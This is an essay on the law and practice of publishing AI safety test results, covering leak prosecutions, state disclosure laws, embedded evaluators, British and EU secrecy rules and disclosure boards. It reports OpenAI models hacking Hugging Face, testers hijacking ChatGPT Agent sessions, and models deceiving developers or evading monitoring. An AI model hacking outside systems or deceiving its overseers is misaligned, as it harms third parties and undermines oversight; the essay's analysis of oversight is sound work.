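The prosecution of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, ended without an American court ruling on whether the First Amendment protected him. In 2019 a grand jury charged him with 17 Espionage Act offences, a few of which rested on publication alone. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information, and the judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in a British prison. Prosecutors accused him of helping his source, Chelsea Manning, try to crack a password, which an ordinary reporter would not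 do. But some of the charges described things reporters regularly do, such as encouraging a source to provide documents.

The government usually goes after the source rather than the publisher, but the investigation can still affect the reporter. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that journalists have no First Amendment right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew Biden-era limits on seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter, Hannah Natanson, while investigating a government contractor. A journalist who received an AI test result would have to assume that investigators might identify the sender through the journalist's phone.

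### The case for punishment and the case for publication

The government's first argument is that a leaker cannot know everything the agency knows. A tester sees one result, while the agency may also know that a patch is a week away, that a foreign service is using the same flaw, or that an apparently harmless score would complete an adversary's picture of American defences. Voters did not choose the tester or the editor and cannot remove them if they are wrong. A mistaken disclosure about AI may also be harder to repair than one about diplomatic history was, since a capable model might help an attacker turn a hint about a flaw into a working exploit before defenders can respond.

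Leaks could also end the testing, because developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, on a promise of confidentiality, and might stop if results kept appearing in newspapers. Congress has provided lawful channels, and testers accepted the limits on disclosure in return for access. A public-interest defence would make the secret itself an issue at trial, because prosecutors could rebut the defence only by explaining to a jury what damage the leak had done. The government might drop strong cases rather than do that.

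The press answers that the officials with the most to hide control both the secret and the channels for complaining about it. The DNI's office delayed a complaint about the handling of intelligence by eight months, and Gabbard later sought a criminal investigation of a whistleblower who had followed the rules. Predictions of damage also have a poor record. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

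Newspapers commonly consult officials before printing a secret and leave out operational details, so a story could warn that a model can attack water plants without explaining how. Plant operators could then disconnect equipment, and legislators could ask why the model was on sale. The threat of prison discourages careful disclosures like this as well as reckless ones, while officials who leak flattering secrets rarely face charges.

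The government is right to keep exploit code and test items secret, because they help attackers far more than they inform voters. The press has the better argument when it wants to publish only the conclusion that a widely sold model is dangerous, especially after the developer has had time to respond. Judges can take that difference into account when the government asks them to stop a newspaper from publishing, because they must consider how direct and immediate the harm would be. But if the tester is prosecuted under section 798, the maximum penalty is the same for disclosing a classified one-sentence warning as for disclosing the classified code behind it.

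## What developers, independent evaluators and other countries can publish

The criminal laws that a government tester risks breaking by publishing a classified finding do not apply to someone who established the same fact independently. A company, a nonprofit laboratory or a foreign government can run its own tests on a frontier model, and US officials generally cannot classify what a private party finds with its own staff and money. But contracts and other countries' secrecy laws still restrict publication.

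### What developers report about government tests

The safety reports that developers publish with major models cover the developers' own tests at length but include little about the government's. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists AISI, CAISI and the nonprofit METR as outside testers but gives none of their results. CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence, so a company would probably need CAISI's agreement to publish them.

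Companies have published some government findings after fixing the problem. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these with a known way of hijacking AI agents and could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic published a similar account of weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found in its filters. These disclosures were useful, but reporting a flaw that has already been fixed reflects well on both the company and the testers. They have less incentive to disclose a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to remove.

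### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days.

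California's legislators tried to keep SB 53 from conflicting with federal secrecy. A developer may cut passages from what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It must then describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Because the federal testing framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether its nondisclosure terms amount to a contract. If they do, and if they are broad, the executive could in effect excuse a participating company from some of its duties under SB 53.

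Suppose a developer finds that its model can attack industrial controllers, and the model also scores high for this ability on the NSA's classified benchmark. The developer must summarise its own result and leave out the NSA's. It would face a harder problem if its own tests were reassuring and the NSA's were alarming. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that published a reassuring conclusion despite holding a contrary classified score might break that rule, and could not easily defend itself in open court. It could avoid the problem by publishing its own scores without an overall conclusion, or by holding the model back.

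California's duty to publish begins only when a developer deploys a model. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and the state keeps those summaries confidential. A finding about an unreleased model can therefore stay unpublished until the company deploys the model.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

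The most serious private finding of 2026 concerned unreleased models. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement describes the weaknesses as mathematical and long-standing (Anthropic, 2026). They do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

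The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They published their conclusion and their decision to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published four more papers, including a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards. An IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten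 post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack.

The company appears to publish attacks that don't threaten anything in use and to withhold those that do. Security researchers follow a similar custom with software flaws, reporting them privately to the maker and describing them publicly once a patch exists. The comparison is weaker for mathematical attacks on encryption, because replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years and the joint statement sets no date for releasing the details.

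It is also unclear how freely the companies chose to stay silent. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both of them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the report. If the report is accurate, the agency wanted to prevent further findings as well as control the release of existing ones. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. No evidence has emerged of a legal order, and the companies had good reasons to withhold a working attack. But the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline in June, so Anthropic may feel obliged to comply with an official request.

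On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Britain confirmed the finding the next day, before the companies announced it. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also confirmed that it was unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published that Monday, which the NSA's warning had left unclear. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

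This partial disclosure gave organisations a reason to act without revealing to attackers where to look, but it also caused confusion. ITPro reported rumours that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. The companies' hurry is hard to reconcile with the advice of the NCSC, which kept its existing timetable. According to the NCSC's statement, its chief executive, Richard Horne, asked organisations to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. Hospitals and banks cannot see the evidence they would need to judge which date is safer for their own systems.

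### The Hugging Face hacking incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and an outside group both published reports within weeks. In its report, released on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The outside report was METR's *Brief independent investigation*, which examined how OpenAI's models had behaved, reasoned and worked together during the hack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered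 significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could publish, but their short time on site limited how much they could establish.

State law probably did not require either report. California treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers report even these incidents to the state in confidence. OpenAI published because the hack hit another company and alarmed the public, and neither would be true of a similar failure inside its own network.

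California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may make more internal records public as evidence, although OpenAI can ask the judge to seal them.

Employees took a risk in helping the outside investigators. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. The public cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. California protects eligible staff who report a danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but this protection may not cover a conversation with a visiting evaluator.

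### What embedded evaluators may publish

After the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September to give them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed that month's White House accord, in which developers agreed to outside assessment. The evaluators then had to negotiate what they could publish. Reuters reported in October that the companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The two sides struggled to agree because the same information can be both a trade secret and essential evidence about risk.

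Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted information.

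Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse by malicious actors and commercial sensitivity, which can apply to information about computing power and training, as reasons for keeping some evidence private. Evaluators who have seen that evidence can at least publish their reasoned conclusions. Not all evaluators can do this, because Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, is in that tier.

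OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The detailed terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request cuts to intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

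Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, has agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence supporting a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

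| Evaluator and company | Can the company block a finding? | What it can cut | What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No, for risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined categories | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, because publication needs approval | Anything, in effect | No public terms |
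| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Only findings that rest on unconfirmed staff conversations | Confidential information, including evidence | How cuts and refused attestations affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for models used only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

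METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest in the table. OpenAI's most serious restriction is its ban on publishing results about internal models, because those models may be more capable than anything on sale and outsiders have no other way to test them. However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep a bad result from the people who oversee them.

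Critics also object to the limits on assessors' access. Assessors at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, unless the company is involved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair answer for a first pilot, but the programme still falls well short of what Altman promised.

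None of the published terms gives the US government a say over these reports. But it could influence them indirectly if a developer agreed with the NSA to withhold a method, then exercised its right to redact that method from an evaluator's report.

### How redaction affected METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has usually seen the unredacted text, so it can compare what the company knew with what the public read. For its first review, in October 2025, METR also interviewed key employees and received written answers to its questions. It found the redactions justified on balance. When it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) formally assessed the redactions, using criteria that included their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

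METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers a simple way to judge whether the published argument is complete.

The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were less reassuring. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would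 have told readers more. The public sentence was probably accurate, but it gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the factor-of-two threshold.

In October METR reviewed the same report's section on misalignment, which concerns models acting against their developers' wishes. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

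METR's own assessment of Anthropic's research pace, published on 5 November, lost the most to redaction. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. It was very important that the conclusion reached the public, but outside researchers cannot check the reasoning and must rely on METR's reputation.

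The cuts got heavier over the year, but the subject also changed. Evidence about how a company accelerates its research is more useful to its rivals than evidence about whether its models misbehave. Anthropic's reason for cutting the research evidence is also about safety, because rivals who copied the methods would advance faster too.

### What Britain's AISI can test and publish

Since 2025, AISI has published more about American models than CAISI has. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also publishes combined results without naming models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems and described how quickly their abilities had grown. Combined results let an agency warn the public about a general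 danger without identifying a developer's weaknesses, though customers cannot use them to choose a safer product.

AISI depends on developers to give it access to unreleased models because no British law requires them to. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although American bodies had access. It was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Politico then reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models abroad until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all launched on 22 September.

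A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The two accounts are compatible if American testers had finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before release. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* suspected a broader protectionist shift among American technology companies.

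The request, as reported, would delay foreign tests rather than forbid them, though a delay may be enough to prevent some findings. After release, AISI can test a model only as any customer can, with the model's safeguards in place. American officials have no legal power to censor a British report, but they can prevent its findings by controlling access to the models.

### Who can stop publication in Britain

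AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can decline to publish its results without giving a legal reason. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also protects information that the United States supplies in confidence. A civil servant who discloses it without authority commits a crime if the disclosure is damaging, and a journalist who knowingly passes it on may commit one too. Members of the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC's parent, GCHQ, commit a crime by disclosing anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed in 2002 that the Act contains no public-interest defence.

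British judges are also more willing than American ones to stop publication in advance. In September 2023 the High Court barred the press from reporting a leak of data on Afghans who had sought refuge in Britain, or revealing that the order existed. The order lasted until July 2025.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is the UK Parliament's counterpart to the American intelligence committees. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members, and each House appoints its own. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send every report to the Prime Minister before publication. It must remove anything the Prime Minister, after consulting the committee, considers "prejudicial to the continued discharge of the functions" of the intelligence agencies, and it must tell readers whether it has removed anything.

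If the committee obtained a GCHQ test result showing that a model could break into power stations, the Prime Minister could keep it out of the committee's report. Unlike the US Senate and House, Parliament has no power under the Act to overrule that decision by a vote. The Prime Minister's power is limited to material that would harm the agencies' work, and does not cover material that is only politically embarrassing.

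The Prime Minister can also delay a report by not answering, because the Act sets no deadline for a reply. The committee sent Boris Johnson its finished report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019, after the agencies had agreed the cuts. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election. Johnson approved the report on 13 December, the day after he won, but only the committee could publish it, and the new Parliament had no committee until July 2020. The committee published it on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it.

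Other parliamentary committees can publish without the Prime Minister's consent. Byrne's committee can question AISI and publish the answers, but ministers decide what officials may tell it. A member of Parliament who obtained a result could read it out in the Commons, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects speech there from the courts.

### The European Union's confidentiality rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026.

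Article 78 of the Act restricts disclosure of the results. The Commission, national regulators and any outside experts they appoint must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. The article specifically protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and information classified under EU or national law. US classification does not by itself bind the Commission, but the EU agreed in 2007 to protect US classified information it receives.

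Article 78 does not make every result secret. The Commission could probably publish a bare conclusion, such as that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, if the text revealed no trade secret and did not harm an investigation. But the Act does not require it to publish its evaluations, and the possibility of a lawsuit from a developer gives it good reason to be cautious. Members of the public can request EU documents under a 2001 regulation, which has exceptions for public security, commercial interests and investigations.

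European rules may lead developers to publish more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, commits them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Like California's law, the code lets the developer decide first what to cut.

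## Laws that order publication or give the decision to an independent board

British ministers and the European Commission do not have to publish what their testers find, and no US statute appears to require CAISI or the NSA to do so. Congress could pass one modeled on laws that require regular public reports, order the release of specific records by a deadline, or let a board decide what to release. An administration that prefers secrecy can resist each kind of law in a different way.

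### A duty to publish, with a classified annex

Many federal laws require an agency to report to Congress in unclassified form but let it put secrets in a classified annex. The agency decides what belongs in the annex, so the public version can omit the most important number. The public version of the yearly count of software flaws does this.

The best comparison for AI testing is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to grade weapons they wanted to buy. The director must send Congress an annual report and, if that report is classified, an unclassified version. For decades the office posted the public version online, so readers could learn which ships, aircraft and missiles had performed poorly in tests without learning how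 to defeat them.

In 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website, although the law requires it to post them, according to Military Times. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card, even for reports that had been public for years. A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports.

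That argument has some force. Under the classification rules, facts that are harmless individually can already be secret in combination, and AI makes combining them easier. But anybody could have copied the old reports while they were online, and Military Times does not describe any decision to classify them. Classifying them would have required an official to identify the damage that disclosure could do, a step that restricting the website avoided.

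A May 2025 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already led to cuts of about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget, which he justified as a way to save money. A legal duty to publish test reports has little effect if few people remain to run the tests. CAISI's small budget would be easy to cut in the same way.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking for answers by 26 August, but they had no quick way to force the reports back online. Since a 1997 Supreme Court ruling, individual members of Congress can rarely sue over a general loss of legislative power, and private citizens may struggle to show that a missing report harmed them personally. A FOIA request for the unclassified text is more promising but usually slow.

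A publisher can also comply while revealing very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI meets California's transparency law with a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. He wants a federal regulator that can set minimum standards for such documents. A law aimed at government testers would need similar standards. If it required only "a report on evaluations", the agency could publish the number of tests and put every score in the annex.

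The reported halt on CAISI's assessments in 2026 was only a change of policy. If a statute had required publication, even without penalties, the order to stop would have broken the law, and an employee who gave a withheld, unclassified report to a newspaper would have had a much stronger claim to whistleblower protection.

### An order to release named records by a deadline

Congress can also order the release of a particular set of files. It did so in November 2025 for the Justice Department's records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The department had announced in July that it would release nothing more. The House passed the bill 427 to 1, the Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and Trump, who had opposed it until a few days earlier, signed it.

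The *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to publish all unclassified records on nine subjects in a searchable, downloadable form. Its drafters anticipated several ways in which officials might resist:

- The department may not withhold or delay a record because of embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity.
- It may withhold only listed kinds of material. These include victims' personal details, child sexual abuse material, anything that would jeopardise an active investigation, and information that is in fact properly classified.
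- It must declassify covered information "to the maximum extent possible" and publish an unclassified summary of whatever it keeps secret.
- It must justify every redaction in the Federal Register and to Congress.
- It must also publish any decision after 1 July 2025 to classify covered information, with the date, the classifying authority and a summary of the reasons.

The rule on late classification would help most with AI findings. If a similar clause had covered the AI testing framework, which a White House official first called unclassified, the government would have had to publish who classified it, when and why.

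The Justice Department complied late and in part. On the deadline, 19 December 2025, it published only some of the files, many with heavy redactions. On 30 January 2026 it released over three million additional pages and declared that it had met its obligations. It also withheld or redacted about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, including the privilege for internal deliberation. The act lists no such exception, and it expressly covers the department's internal communications about whether to charge Epstein or his associates. In the same release, the department failed to redact some victims' names, although the act allowed it to.

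The act contains no penalty and no provision for court review. Its sponsors, Democrat Ro Khanna and Republican Thomas Massie, asked a federal judge in New York handling a related criminal case to appoint an outside monitor. He refused in January, ruling that he had no authority in that case to supervise the department's compliance. The department later let members of Congress read less redacted copies on its premises.

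The law still achieved far more than letters or hearings had. A department that had refused to release anything published millions of pages in ten weeks. Much of this was due to nearly unanimous support in Congress and intense public interest, which AI test results lack. A similar law on AI would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

A law ordering publication works best for existing documents that Congress can name. The AI testing framework is a good candidate because the government's own index gives its title, date and length, so Congress could order its release in a single sentence. Future evaluations are harder to cover because the law would have to describe them by category, and officials could argue that a particular document doesn't fit.

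### How the Kennedy assassination board decided

Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived suspicion that the government was hiding evidence about President Kennedy's murder, and in 1992 Congress responded with a law that presumed every record about it should be public. The law gave decisions about release to the Assassination Records Review Board, whose five members were private citizens with security clearances. The President nominated them after considering suggestions from associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them. The President could dismiss a member only for causes such as neglect of duty.

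A disputed record went through these steps:

1. Each agency had 300 days to find its records, send the National Archives whatever it was willing to release, and identify what it wanted to withhold.
2. The board examined the disputed text in full.
3. The agency had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that release would cause one of a short list of harms, such as exposing an intelligence agent who still needed protection. For intelligence and defence secrets, the harm also had to outweigh the public interest.
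4. The board voted, told the agency and announced its decision in the Federal Register.
5. The President then had 30 days to overrule the board on an executive branch record. He had to decide personally and explain the decision in an unclassified written certification.
6. If he did nothing, the board's decision stood. Text that the board agreed to withhold received a date for release or further review.

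This reversed the usual burden, under which officials need only describe a reasonable expectation of damage. The board expected evidence about each passage. Unlike the panel that hears classification appeals today, it had no members from the agencies that hold the classified information.

The board voted on more than 27,000 records and got agencies to agree to release about 33,000 more without a vote. The FBI appealed some of the early decisions to President Clinton but later withdrew the appeals. Clinton does not appear to have overruled the board on any record. The requirement that he object personally probably helped, because few officials want to take up a President's time with a redaction in a thirty-year-old memo.

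The board took longer to set up than the statute suggests. George H. W. Bush signed the law in October 1992 but left office without appointing anyone, and the members were not sworn in until April 1994. The board closed in September 1998. When he signed the law, Bush also said that Congress could not limit his constitutional authority to protect certain executive information. A later President could have used that argument to justify ignoring the board, but it went untested at the time because Clinton broadly supported release.

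The law set a final deadline of 26 October 2017 for releasing everything, unless the President certified that continued secrecy was necessary. Trump released thousands of records around that date but postponed others at the request of the CIA and FBI, and Biden postponed some again. Trump ordered full release in January 2025, and the Archives published most of the remaining text that March. The board had closed before the 2017 deadline, so no independent body was challenging the agencies' requests.

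A similar board for AI would suit a finding such as "this model can attack industrial controllers". The NSA would have to prove that publishing that sentence would do serious harm, and the President would have to sign a public certification to keep it secret. The board would be much less useful for a result about a model released last week, unless Congress shortened the search from 300 days to a few.

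### A privacy board that could report but not release

Congress gave a weaker role to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. Its five members have security clearances, and the board can examine classified records. It must publish its reports as far as the protection of classified information allows, but it cannot declassify anything.

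The board was still useful despite that limit. In January 2014 it published a report on the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed the previous June. A majority concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. For its next report, on another surveillance programme, the board persuaded intelligence agencies to declassify many facts. It depended on their cooperation, which was easier to get after Snowden's leaks had made secrecy on these subjects damaging to them.

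In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, including its chair. That left one member, two short of the quorum needed to issue reports as a board. Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. In May a trial judge ordered their return, ruling that Congress had meant members to be independent even though the board's statute did not expressly limit the President's power to remove them. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks.

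By emptying seats on the board, Trump left it unable to approve any report, without having to object to one, order a redaction or explain why anything should stay secret. A law that required a board's vote before any AI finding could be published would have the same weakness.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect such boards by letting the President dismiss members only for specified causes. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of that protection. The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these.

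On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must therefore be able to fire at will the people who exercise it for him. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the history was much less clear than Roberts suggested and predicted chaos for lower courts and agencies.

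The decision may still allow removal protections for some boards, because Roberts did not define executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities the Court treats as executive: issuing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases within an agency, and suing in the government's name. Roberts also acknowledged that some offices have no executive power, citing an earlier passage about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

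An AI board's chance of keeping its members would therefore depend on its job:

| What the board does | Could Congress stop the President dismissing members at will? |
|---|---|
| Forces developers to hand over models | Almost certainly not, because it would enforce a law against private parties |
| Orders agencies to release classified findings | Probably not, because it would direct executive officials in handling national security secrets |
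| Studies results and publishes its own report | Possibly, because its work is investigative and informative |

The majority in *Slaughter* seems unlikely to let Congress give control over national security information to a board whose members the President cannot dismiss, since the Court described that control as a presidential responsibility in *Egan*. There is a respectable counterargument that the Court's clearest statement of the President's removal power concerns agencies that execute a law "against private parties", while a declassification board acts only on the government. Even so, the board with the best claim to independence is one like the privacy board, which cannot release secrets.

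If a court struck down the removal protection, the rest of the law would probably survive. Roberts noted that the Court has usually cut out the invalid clause and left the agency in place. The Kennedy board's other rules, including the burden of proof and the President's personal certification, do not depend on its members being protected from removal.

### What Congress could still build

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can require a board to have a quorum or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These rules stop a President's loyalists from acting alone, which helps when a board might approve something harmful. They could backfire for a disclosure board, because a President who opposes publication gets that result if the board cannot act.

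Congress could solve that problem by making publication the default. A law could require an agency to publish the score and conclusion of each evaluation within 60 days and keep the test items in a classified annex. The agency could ask a board for permission to withhold more. If the board refused, or had too few members to vote, the agency would have to publish the material unless the President personally certified a specific harm. Dismissing board members would therefore speed up publication. Because the President would make the final decision, the scheme would be easier to defend in court than a law that ordered him to reveal a secret.

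A law that makes publication the default still needs someone to enforce it, so Congress could include a right to sue like the one in FOIA. Judges would probably defer to the President's certification, but they could order an agency to publish if the President had not issued one.

Congress could also put testers in its own branch. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give executive powers to an officer it can remove, such as the Comptroller General, so the GAO could not compel a developer to submit a model. It could test publicly sold models and publish its findings. But it would need the NSA's information to report on the NSA's results, and it could not declassify that information itself.

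### Who could publish results under the AI bills

None of the AI bills that Congress considered in 2025 and 2026 had become law by early December 2026. They differ on whether anyone outside the government and the developer would see test results.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create the strongest duty to submit to testing but the weakest duty to publish. The Energy Department would run "standardized and classified testing" of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, looking for loss of control, deception by the AI system, danger to critical infrastructure and usefulness to foreign adversaries. Developers would have to take part and supply their code or model files on request. Those that refused could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

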